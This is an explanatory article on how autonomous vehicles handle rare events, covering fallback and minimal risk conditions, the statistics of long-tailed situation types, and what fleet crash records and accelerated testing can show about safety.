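# Rare events and safe-stop fallbacks in autonomous vehicles

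## How a driverless car handles what it was not built for

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software and sensors do the driving for all or part of a trip. The best-known form is the driverless taxi, or robotaxi, which carries passengers through a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a robotaxi service in several American cities. Sherwood News put the service at half a million paid rides a week, with a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025.

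Nearly all of the driving on those rides is routine. The safety problem comes from rare events, such as a flooded underpass, a mattress on the road, or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a roundabout. Each is unlikely on any given trip, but there are so many that no developer can list them all in advance. A driverless car therefore needs a general way to cope with situations its makers did not foresee.

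### One trip across town

The field's standard glossary, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016, limits the driving task to what happens in real time on the road: watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, steering, controlling speed and signalling. Choosing the destination, as a passenger does when ordering a robotaxi, is not part of the driving task.

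A driverless car turns into a street where a delivery van blocks part of the lane and a cyclist is riding ahead. The first step is sensing, in which software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The second is prediction, in which the software estimates where each moving object will be over the following seconds. In this case, the cyclist will probably swing out to pass the van. The software then plans a path and a speed based on that estimate, such as staying behind the cyclist until the van is out of the way. The last step, control, converts the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats continually with new data.

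European law similarly separates driving decisions from vehicle control. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) uses "tactical function" for perceiving the surroundings and making decisions such as whether to overtake, and "operational function" for making small, constant corrections to steering, braking and acceleration. The stages need not be separate programs, and some developers now train a single network "end to end", from sensor data to driving behaviour.

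An unfamiliar situation can upset any part of this cycle. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman recalls a sensing failure in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A system that correctly labels a loose horse may still predict its path badly, since horses don't move like cyclists. Even when sensing and prediction both work, a road crew may leave the car with no permissible way forward.

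### The automated driving system and its limits

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, based on how the work is divided between the person and the system. Up to Level 2, a person drives with varying degrees of support. A Level 3 ADS drives by itself but may need a person to take over, and that person has to be ready. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody has that duty. If a Level 4 ADS cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a safe state without a human driver, because the passenger may be asleep or the car may be empty.

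A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the developer designed it. An ODD can limit road types, weather, speeds, times of day and geographic area. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A Level 5 system would have no such limits, although SAE International allows that white-out snow or a flooded road could force it to pull over and wait.

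Two features of the operational design domain (ODD) matter for rare events. First, its edge can be blurred. Lane markings fade and reappear, rain starts and stops, and SAE International leaves it to the automated driving system to determine when such a change is serious enough to require a response. Second, an ODD restricts conditions, but a great deal can still happen within them. A dry city street at noon may be well within a robotaxi's ODD even if someone has dropped a wardrobe on it. J3016 gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that encounters unannounced roadworks inside its ODD and cannot get past them without help.

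The manufacturer assigns the label "Level 4", and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify it for a given system. J3016 imposes no requirements of its own. The label indicates what the manufacturer intends the car to do when it gets into trouble, but is very little evidence of how well the car does it.

### Fallback, manoeuvre and end state

J3016 defines fallback as the response to either a failure that keeps the automated driving system (ADS) from driving reliably or an exit from its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in. At Level 4, the ADS itself must respond by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

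J3016 has no separate entry for the driving that leads to a minimal risk condition (MRC). ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) as the manoeuvre that an automated driving system (ADS) performs during fallback to reach the MRC. For example, if a robotaxi loses a vital sensor, switches on its hazard lights and pulls over to the shoulder, pulling over is the MRM. Once parked there, the car is in an MRC.

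The end state depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while an immediate halt might be right for a slow city shuttle whose forward lidar is damaged. J3016 also accepts a stop in the vehicle's own travel path. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) finds the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous, because it could mean either the state a system can attain or the state one should expect of it.

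The word "minimal" is stronger than the definitions. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June of that year BSI had changed this to a state that reduces the risk. The United Nations has since dropped the word and uses the term "mitigated risk condition". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that catalogues vehicle regulations, lists the regulation as number 185. Its *ADS* entry on a companion technical regulation records a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table.

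The change of name has not settled where the car should stop. Under a proposal for official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car would be expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, somewhere off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. The new term has also not been adopted everywhere. GlobalAutoRegs describes China's mandatory standard of July 2026 using the older terms "minimum risk maneuver" and "minimum risk condition".

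Under all of these definitions, an ADS can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre only if enough of it still works. For cases where too little works, such as a loss of both main and backup power, J3016 describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which other parts of the vehicle bring it to a controlled stop wherever it is. SAE International doesn't count this as fallback.

### Driving cautiously, stopping, and asking a person

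The wardrobe on the dry street fits the strict definition of fallback badly, because nothing in the car has failed and the car is still within its operational design domain (ODD). It has met something it has no good response to. Developers then rely on fallback in a looser, everyday sense, which includes three kinds of response that news reports often fail to distinguish.

The mildest response is a conservative default, in which the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving but slows down, leaves more room, or yields when it does not strictly have to. Under J3016, this is still normal operation because the system is performing its ordinary task.

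A driverless car may pause and then carry on, as any driver does when a ball rolls into the road. ISO does not count such a temporary stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), provided that the automated driving system (ADS) can still do its job and remains within the conditions it was designed for. An MRM is a last resort, and once it has begun the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically. To a bystander, the two kinds of stop may look identical for the first minute.

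A person can help from a distance through remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the person gives the automated driving system (ADS) information or advice, and the ADS continues to do all the driving. SAE International's example is a car that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. Under SAE J3016, this is not driving automation.

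A single incident can involve several of these responses. In the bag example, the car pauses, receives advice and drives on without performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the assistant had been unavailable, the pause might have become one.

SAE International classes a system as Level 3 if it sometimes needs a remote human to perform the fallback. By this definition, a Level 4 car can reach a safe state without remote assistance, which only helps a trip to continue. Koopman argues that this understates the role of remote assistants. He says they play an essential part in safety, for instance when they judge whether a traffic light is red, and that outside very constrained conditions robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without them. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a car that can always stop by itself may still depend on a person's answer for what it does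 next. If that answer is wrong, the car may drive into danger without triggering its fallback.

### Three meanings of "rare"

People who call a situation rare may mean that human drivers seldom meet it. Koopman mentions a stop sign he has seen at naval air stations that tells drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Most motorists will never come across one.

They may also mean that the situation is rare in the training data, the recorded or simulated driving from which the software learned. Rain is familiar to every driver, but it is new to a system whose developers collected data only on sunny days. Conversely, a developer who simulated the jet fighters ten thousand times would have made them commonplace for the software. By Koopman's own definition, an edge case is anything that the training data under-represents or leaves out, however ordinary people may find it.

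A data set can lack a particular combination of familiar objects. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, and any good data set will contain many examples of each. But at the fixed sign the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and then go, while for the road worker it should wait until the sign turns to "slow".

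The remaining sense concerns exposure. An event may be rare per mile and still happen constantly to a large fleet. Waymo states that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles every week. Take an event that occurs on average once per million miles:

4,000,000 miles per week × 1 event per 1,000,000 miles = 4 events per week

That is about 200 a year. If 3,000 cars shared those miles equally, each would encounter the event about once in 14 years. Waymo (2026) equates the 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026 with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or somewhat under 900,000 miles per lifetime. A motorist would therefore encounter the event roughly once in a lifetime, while the fleet would already have encountered it about 270 times. These estimates matter only to an order of magnitude, since they assume that the event is equally likely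 on every mile, which is true of few real events (snow, for example, is more common in Denver than in Phoenix).

So "it was a rare event" is a weak excuse for an operator of that size, at least for events in this range. Other events are so rare that even such a fleet has not yet encountered them, and there may be very many kinds. Engineers call this a long-tail, or heavy-tail, distribution, in which a huge number of situations are each unlikely but together account for a substantial share of the total risk. Koopman compares it to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which probably won't include the top prize, the outcome that matters most. In driving, the equivalent of the top prize is a severe crash.

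Because of the long tail of rare events, developers prepare for the situations they know of or can find, and rely on the general fallback for everything else. They prepare by adding training data or a specific response, then testing the result. The fallback can deal with events that nobody listed, but it needs some sign in the data that something is wrong, and then a place where a stopped car does little harm. If it also depends on a remote person, that person has to be free to answer, which is harder to arrange when a power cut has stopped a few hundred cars at once.

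## Why many rare situations add up to a large risk

Per-case handling means finding rare situations one at a time and building a response to each. How much it can reduce risk depends on how many types of situation share that risk. Suppose two fleets each run into a dangerous surprise once per million miles, so nobody could tell them apart on the first day of testing. The first fleet's surprises come from a hundred types of situation, and its engineers will eventually handle them all if they keep driving and fixing. The second fleet's come from a hundred thousand types, so its engineers may work just as hard for decades and make little progress.

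### The unseen rate

The unseen rate is the combined rate per mile of all the situation types that have not yet occurred in testing or service. To calculate it, suppose type i occurs at random, λi times per mile on average. The chance that it has not occurred after T miles is exp(−λi·T), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A type that occurs once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of not occurring in the first million miles, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of not occurring in the first ten million.

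If engineers fix every type the first time they see it, only the types still out of sight pose a danger. Each contributes its rate multiplied by the chance that it is still unseen. Adding these up over all types gives:

unseen rate after T miles = Σ λi · exp(−λi·T)

Miller (1985) derived the same sum for NASA in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, with software bugs in place of road situations. The number of types can be infinite if their rates add up to a finite total.

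A frequent type adds little to the sum because it has almost certainly turned up already, and an extremely rare one adds little because it hardly ever happens. Bishop and Bloomfield show in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* that, after T miles, a type contributes most if its rate is 1/T per mile, and that its contribution is then 1/(e·T). After a billion miles, the largest individual contributions therefore come from types that occur about once in a billion miles.

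N types together can therefore contribute at most N/(e·T) surprises per mile, whatever their rates. For a hundred types and a billion miles, the limit is one surprise per 27 million miles. For a hundred thousand types it is one per 27,000 miles, which tells us nothing useful about a fleet that started at the much lower rate of one per million. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the limit on programs from an earlier software experiment, which contained 31 known faults, and most of the observed times between failures were longer than the minimum it implied. Calculating the limit requires the number of types, though, and nobody knows that number for situations on the road.

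### A short list and a long list

The two fleets at the start of this section come from *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop. Koopman asks where each fleet would be after a billion miles of testing. The table adds some intermediate steps to his figures.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each type | 1 per 100 million miles | 1 per 100 billion miles |
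| Surprises at the start | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Average occurrences of each type in a billion miles | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types seen at least once | almost certainly all | about 1,000 |
| Surprises after fixing every type seen | 1 per 22 billion miles | 1 per 1.01 million miles |

For the short list, the unseen rate is 100 × 10⁻⁸ × exp(−10), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile. Koopman writes that "with luck" the developer will have fixed all the bugs, and this is very likely, since the chance that any of the hundred types is still unseen is about half a per cent. For the long list, the unseen rate is 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ × exp(−0.01), or about 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. The engineers with the long list have fixed ten times as many problems as those with the short list, but have made their car only 1% safer.

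More driving lowers the long-list fleet's unseen rate very slowly. The fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve that rate, which would take more than 300 years at Waymo's present pace of 4 million miles a week. The short-list fleet would need 69 million miles, or about four months at the same pace.

Koopman calls this obstacle the heavy tail ceiling. His abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing. The ceiling is a practical one, because under the formula the unseen rate keeps falling as long as the fleet keeps driving, but the next worthwhile improvement may take more driving than any company can afford. Koopman was also careful about whether roads are really like this, and put a question mark in brackets after the slide heading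 "Heavy Tail Distribution".

### When some types are rarer than others

Both examples treat every type on a list as equally rare, but real situations differ in frequency. A more realistic model ranks the types from most to least frequent and makes the rate λi of the type at rank i proportional to i^(−α). The tenth type is a hundredth as frequent as the first when α = 2 and about an eighteenth as frequent when α = 1.25, so with the smaller α more of the risk comes from types far down the list. The exponent α has to be above 1, because otherwise the rates of an endless list would add up to infinity.

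A rough argument shows how quickly the unseen rate falls. After T miles, the fleet has probably met the types that occur more often than once in T miles. Since the rates fall as i^(−α), these are the types down to a rank n proportional to T^(1/α). The rates of all types rarer than the one at rank n add up to roughly a constant times n^(1−α). Substituting for n gives an unseen rate that falls as T^(−(1−1/α)). Miller derives the same exponent without assuming a sharp cut-off between seen and unseen types.

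Halving the unseen rate therefore means multiplying the total miles by 2^(α/(α−1)).

| α | Total miles needed to halve the unseen rate | Total miles needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.25 | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times as many | 100 billion times as many |

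Waymo had reported 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. If α were 2, the fleet would reach its next halving at about 1.1 billion miles, roughly four years away at 4 million miles a week. If α were 1.25, the next halving would come at 8.6 billion miles, about 40 years away at the same pace. A growing fleet would get there sooner, but the halving after that would again require 32 times as many total miles.

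Instead of following a power law, the rates may fall by a constant factor from each type to the next. The unseen rate then falls roughly as 1/T, so doubling the miles roughly halves it. Software engineers have found both patterns. Miller mentions debugging experiments in which the failure rates of bugs fell by a constant factor, and data on design errors at IBM that followed a power law. Experience with software therefore gives no strong reason to expect either pattern on the road.

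### Estimating the unseen rate from a log

A developer can estimate the current unseen rate without knowing α or the number of types. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. For driving, the Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven.

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles and logs 20 dangerous surprises. Seven involve debris, five involve flooded lanes and three involve loose animals. The other five are each the only one of their type, such as a street parade or a fallen power line. Dividing those five by the miles driven gives an estimated rate of one surprise of a new type per 400,000 miles. Surprises of all types came once per 100,000 miles, so even perfect fixes for all eight types seen so far would leave about a quarter of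 the original danger.

The chance that type i occurs exactly once in T miles is λi·T·exp(−λi·T). Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once. The method works because this number equals T times the expected unseen rate, so dividing it by T gives that rate.

The same count would distinguish Koopman's two fleets. After a billion miles, each would have recorded about 1,000 surprising encounters, if its engineers kept logging each type after fixing it. In the short-list log, a hundred types would appear about ten times each, and probably none would appear only once. In the long-list log, about 990 types would appear once and about five would appear twice, which gives an estimate of one new surprise per 1.01 million miles. A developer who stops logging a situation once the car can handle it loses this information, because every type then appears to have occurred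 only once.

Estimates from small counts are unreliable, and the five single sightings in the example could easily have been three or eight by chance. In simulated power-law populations with an exponent of 1, the lowest error scores in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) fell from 0.27 with 25 observations to 0.03 with 1,000. A single sighting also provides little data for training a response. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing reasoning to machine-learning systems in use, therefore adds a threshold and counts situations with too few examples, as well as those with none, as gaps in coverage.

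Developers can also check whether their data are complete down to a given frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a developer needs to be confident of having seen every category above that frequency. This is useful for planning, but it gives no upper limit for the combined risk of the rarer categories, which could include every type on Koopman's long list.

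Good–Turing also estimates only the current unseen rate. Predicting how fast that rate will fall requires some idea of the shape of the tail, which a short record may not reveal. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, generated about 50 artificial failures from a process in which fixes never improved reliability. A model with steady improvement fitted those failures about as well as the constant-rate model that had produced them, but the two models' predictions of new bugs over the next period of equal length differed by a factor of about two. Statisticians can predict much better if they can assume a power-law type of tail. In one simulated example, *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) reports satisfactory estimates for future samples up to 10,000 times the size of the original. However, it is uncertain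 whether driving situations have this type of tail.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these results assume that each type of situation keeps a stable rate. A fleet that moves into a new city, or starts driving in snow, meets types whose rates were close to zero in its earlier miles. Bishop and Bloomfield analyse a similar problem in software that switches between several modes of use. Each time the software enters a new mode, earlier testing time counts for almost nothing, and their limit applies again only after the program has covered all the modes. Driving may never reach that point, because streets, vehicles and habits keep changing. An expanding fleet's total mileage therefore overstates its experience of new conditions, such as ice for a fleet that has driven two hundred million miles in Phoenix.

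The occurrences also have to be independent. If one storm floods forty streets, forty cars may report a flooded road on the same afternoon. Flooded roads then look common in the log, although all forty sightings came from one storm.

Whether fixes are perfect matters most when the list of situation types is short. If each fix removed only 90% of the danger from its type, the fleet in Koopman's short-list example would end up with one surprise per 10 million miles instead of one per 22 billion. Nearly all the remaining danger would then come from situations its engineers believed they had dealt with. With the long list, the change would be too small to notice. Fixes can also interact. Miller cites a NASA experiment in which a program with two bugs could fail more often than expected from their separate failure rates.

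The formula counts every surprise equally, whether it ends in a dented bumper or a death. Multiplying each type's rate by the average harm it causes would correct this. If the rarest types are also the most harmful, this weighted risk would fall more slowly than the unseen rate. It would also be harder to measure, because serious harm is rarer than surprise. Researchers call this difficulty the "curse of rarity".

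The most troublesome assumption is that engineers can agree on what counts as a type of situation. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of driving by several schemes. Under a coarse scheme, the first 12,233 segments covered every possible class. Under a finer one, the whole data set covered only 48% of the relevant classes, and 15 of the 175 classes that did occur held three-quarters of the segments. Whether the same data look complete therefore depends on how finely the scheme divides them. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a "case" can be anything from a whole driving situation to a change in one patch of an image.

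A developer could therefore make the unseen rate look better by merging types of situation into broader categories. Any fleet will encounter an "object in road" in its first week, for example. Merging is legitimate only if a car that has learned to handle some situations in a category can handle all of them.

### Whether a general system shortens the list

Those who expect a very long list of rare situations usually point to combinations. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post that discusses self-driving cars, gives the example of a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of problem, and counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible problems. (Counting each set of six once gives 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix by hand.) Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, likewise says there are too many edge cases to catch them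 all, "especially contexts".

One commenter on the forum post replied that having many possible failures does not make failure likely. That is correct and consistent with the formula, since a trillion types of failure matter only if their rates add up to a significant total. But the reply does not show that the total is small.

A better objection is that one fix can cover several types of situation. The formula removes one type at a time, but a system that generalises can learn from a mattress to avoid large objects in the road, including sofas. It can then handle many types, most of which it has never encountered. Another commenter argued that a system good at generalising would also be good at the long tail, or would at least learn as it went along. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* also notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if the system never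 saw it during development.

Suppose that each fix for a type on Koopman's long list also fixes 99 related types. The 100,000 types then behave like 1,000 families, each of which turns up about once per billion miles. After a billion miles, the unseen rate would have fallen by 63% instead of 1%. With families of a thousand types, the long list would behave exactly like the short one. The disagreement is therefore less about how many types of rare situation exist than about how many of them a single fix covers for a particular trained system.

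The groups of situations across which a car can safely generalise may not be the ones a person would choose. A fixed stop sign and a road worker's hand-held one look closely related, but a car that applied what it had learned about one to the other would make a new mistake. In his 2018 abstract, Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations "will help". He doubts that it will be enough, and also wants the car to be able to detect that it is facing a surprise.

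The most direct evidence of whether a car can handle unfamiliar types of situation would be a record of how it behaved the first time it met each type, before being trained on it. Developers can produce similar evidence by keeping whole families of situations out of the training data and then testing the system on them. If the system handles these families nearly as well as the familiar ones, it generalises to situations it was not trained on.

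A fleet's log could provide a second test. Its operator would plot how often situations new to the log turn up, and how often the car handles one badly, against total miles driven in the same cities and conditions. The first rate depends on the driving environment, and the gap between the two would show how well the system handles situations it hasn't seen before. If the second rate kept falling much faster than the first, Koopman's ceiling would be a smaller worry. A model's own account of why it acted would be weaker evidence. A March 2026 dataset paper is titled *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

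### What the public fleet data show

No operator appears to have published either curve, or any other data detailed enough to show the shape of the tail. The closest is a set of Waymo driving recordings described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Automatic filters searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs and picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, as possible long-tail driving. Human reviewers kept some 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

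This gives the total size of the tail under one set of search rules, but not how it divides among types of event. The published recordings are sorted into only 11 groups, such as construction, cyclists and debris, which are much too broad for counting types seen once. 0.03% is about one mile in 3,000, whereas each type in Koopman's examples occurs once in 100 million miles or less often. A log of 6.4 million miles would probably contain only six or seven of his surprises across all types. The data do allow a modest test of generalisation, because some cities appear only in the part that Xu and colleagues reserved for testing.

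Other collections are even less suited to the question because their makers sought unusual scenes. *nuReasoning* (2026) warns that the proportions in its data reflect deliberate selection, not how often events occur in routine driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* partly defines the tail as whatever lies beyond the most common 80% of driving in an older dataset. By that rule, all night-time driving belongs to the long tail, even though nightfall is predictable. *Dash2Sim* (2026) states that the situations within a fixed operational design domain are heavy-tailed, and that each extra hour of fleet driving mostly adds more of the common ones. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

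*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports a power law in driving data and finds that standard models badly underestimate how often human and automated drivers brake or accelerate much harder than expected. But it measures the size of these deviations, not the number of situation types that cause them. A few types of situation could cause all the extreme braking, and its distribution could still have a heavy tail.

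An operator could narrow the uncertainty by publishing, every year, its rules for sorting situations into types, the number of types seen exactly once, and the miles driven. This would reveal little about its technology.

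## How much evidence shows that rare harms are rare

A fleet that has never killed anyone may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough for a death to be likely. Miles driven without a death put an upper limit on the fleet's plausible death rate, but that limit falls slowly as the miles accumulate.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, λ times per mile on average. The chance of driving n miles without one is then exp(−λn). If λ were high enough to make that chance only 5%, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Setting exp(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so:

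95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an operator whose fleet has driven 30 million miles without a fatal crash can claim with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below one per 10 million miles. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, since a fleet with a rate exactly at that limit would still drive 30 million miles without a fatal crash about one time in twenty.

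*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives the best-known calculation of how far driverless cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

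The benchmark has changed since then. In *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports the regulator's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles required |
|---|---|---|
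| 1994 | 1.73 | 173 million |
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

The easiest claim to support is that a fleet matches the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving any improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so detecting a 20% improvement in the reported injury rate would take 161 million miles.

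*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's models, like those of Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the Gaussian bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the 5-billion-mile figure, which corresponds to about 43 deaths, but it matters much more for a fleet that is far safer than human drivers. For a death rate 80% below the current human rate, RAND's formula gives about 190 million miles for an 80% chance of proving an improvement. That is impossible, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 294 million miles. An exact calculation gives about 620 million miles, over which the fleet could have up to two deaths and still pass.

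### What the crash record can settle

Waymo has by far the largest public record. In 2025, its researchers published peer-reviewed results on 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises them as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026.

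| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

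The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events, with the human rates treated as known. Three crashes is a small count, but it is so far below 58 that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The comparison is also reasonably careful. It uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It counts every crash in which a Waymo car in traffic hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. For the injury benchmark, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the human figures for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

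The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that Waymo is restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. These results are strong evidence about injuries on the surface streets where Waymo has operated, but crash counts don't measure obstruction or delay.

Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. At the current national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles and would have a 6% chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of the usual 95% standard for statistical significance.

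The national rate is a rough benchmark. It covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets, and includes motorcyclists, who according to Kalra and Paddock die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. It is also based on the number of people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo warns that mixing such units can mislead by a factor of nearly two. In 2022, for example, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

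The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because violent impacts cause both. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its system avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it took the place of the other driver. But a driverless car might kill people in ways that human drivers rarely do, such as by failing to recognise a hazard that any adult would notice, and reconstructions of past human crashes would contain few examples of this.

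The figure of 620 million miles calculated above is based on a true death rate for Waymo that is 80% below the current national rate. At its present pace of about 4 million miles a week, the fleet will reach that total in early 2028.

### Testing faster than the road allows

Almost all road miles pass without a dangerous event, so engineers need much less test driving when they estimate how often a danger occurs separately from how the car responds to it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a method that multiplies the frequency of a trigger by the probability that the system behaves hazardously when the trigger occurs.

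Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once per 10,000 miles. If the car passes 30,000 tests of this situation without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure probability below 1 in 10,000. Its rate of such failures on the road is then below one per 100 million miles. The tests provide as much evidence about this situation as 300 million miles of driving, provided they resemble the real encounters.

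Importance sampling uses a similar idea inside a simulator. Suppose the car ahead brakes with full force in 1 of every 10,000 simulated encounters, and the automated driving system (ADS) then crashes one time in ten. The true crash probability is 1 in 100,000 per encounter, which the engineers do not yet know.

1. They change the odds, so that the car ahead brakes with full force in half of the runs.
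2. They run 1,000 encounters. About 500 involve hard braking, and about 50 of those end in a crash.
3. They give each crash a weight equal to its real probability divided by its artificial one. For hard braking this is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of runs: 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

The standard error of this estimate is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need around 5 million runs to be as precise.

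The method depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose an unsuspected fault also makes the ADS crash in 1 of every 100,000 encounters without hard braking, doubling the true risk. Only about 500 of the thousand runs are without hard braking, so there is a 99.5% chance that the study misses this fault. If the fault does appear once, that crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to about 100 times the true risk. The errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the study once will probably get an estimate of about half the true risk, with no sign that anything is wrong.

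Importance sampling estimates vary more in real traffic because a scene may involve a hundred separate choices by other road users. Each choice has a ratio, its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test, and the weight of a run is the product of these ratios. If each ratio is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 5 billion, so a few runs dominate the result. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) attributes the fact that most tests based on importance sampling have covered only simple scenes to this growth in variance.

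Importance splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. A simulator might first look for runs in which two cars get unusually close, then copy those runs and continue each copy independently. Three steps with a probability of 1 in 100 each make up a 1 in a million event, and engineers can measure each step with a modest number of runs. They have to choose the intermediate steps well, which is hard in a complex scene.

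### The curse of rarity

The same shortage of informative events slows training, as *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains. Training adjusts a neural network in small steps and estimates the direction of each step, called the gradient, from a batch of data. If data from ordinary driving contribute nothing to that direction on average, they only add noise to the estimate.

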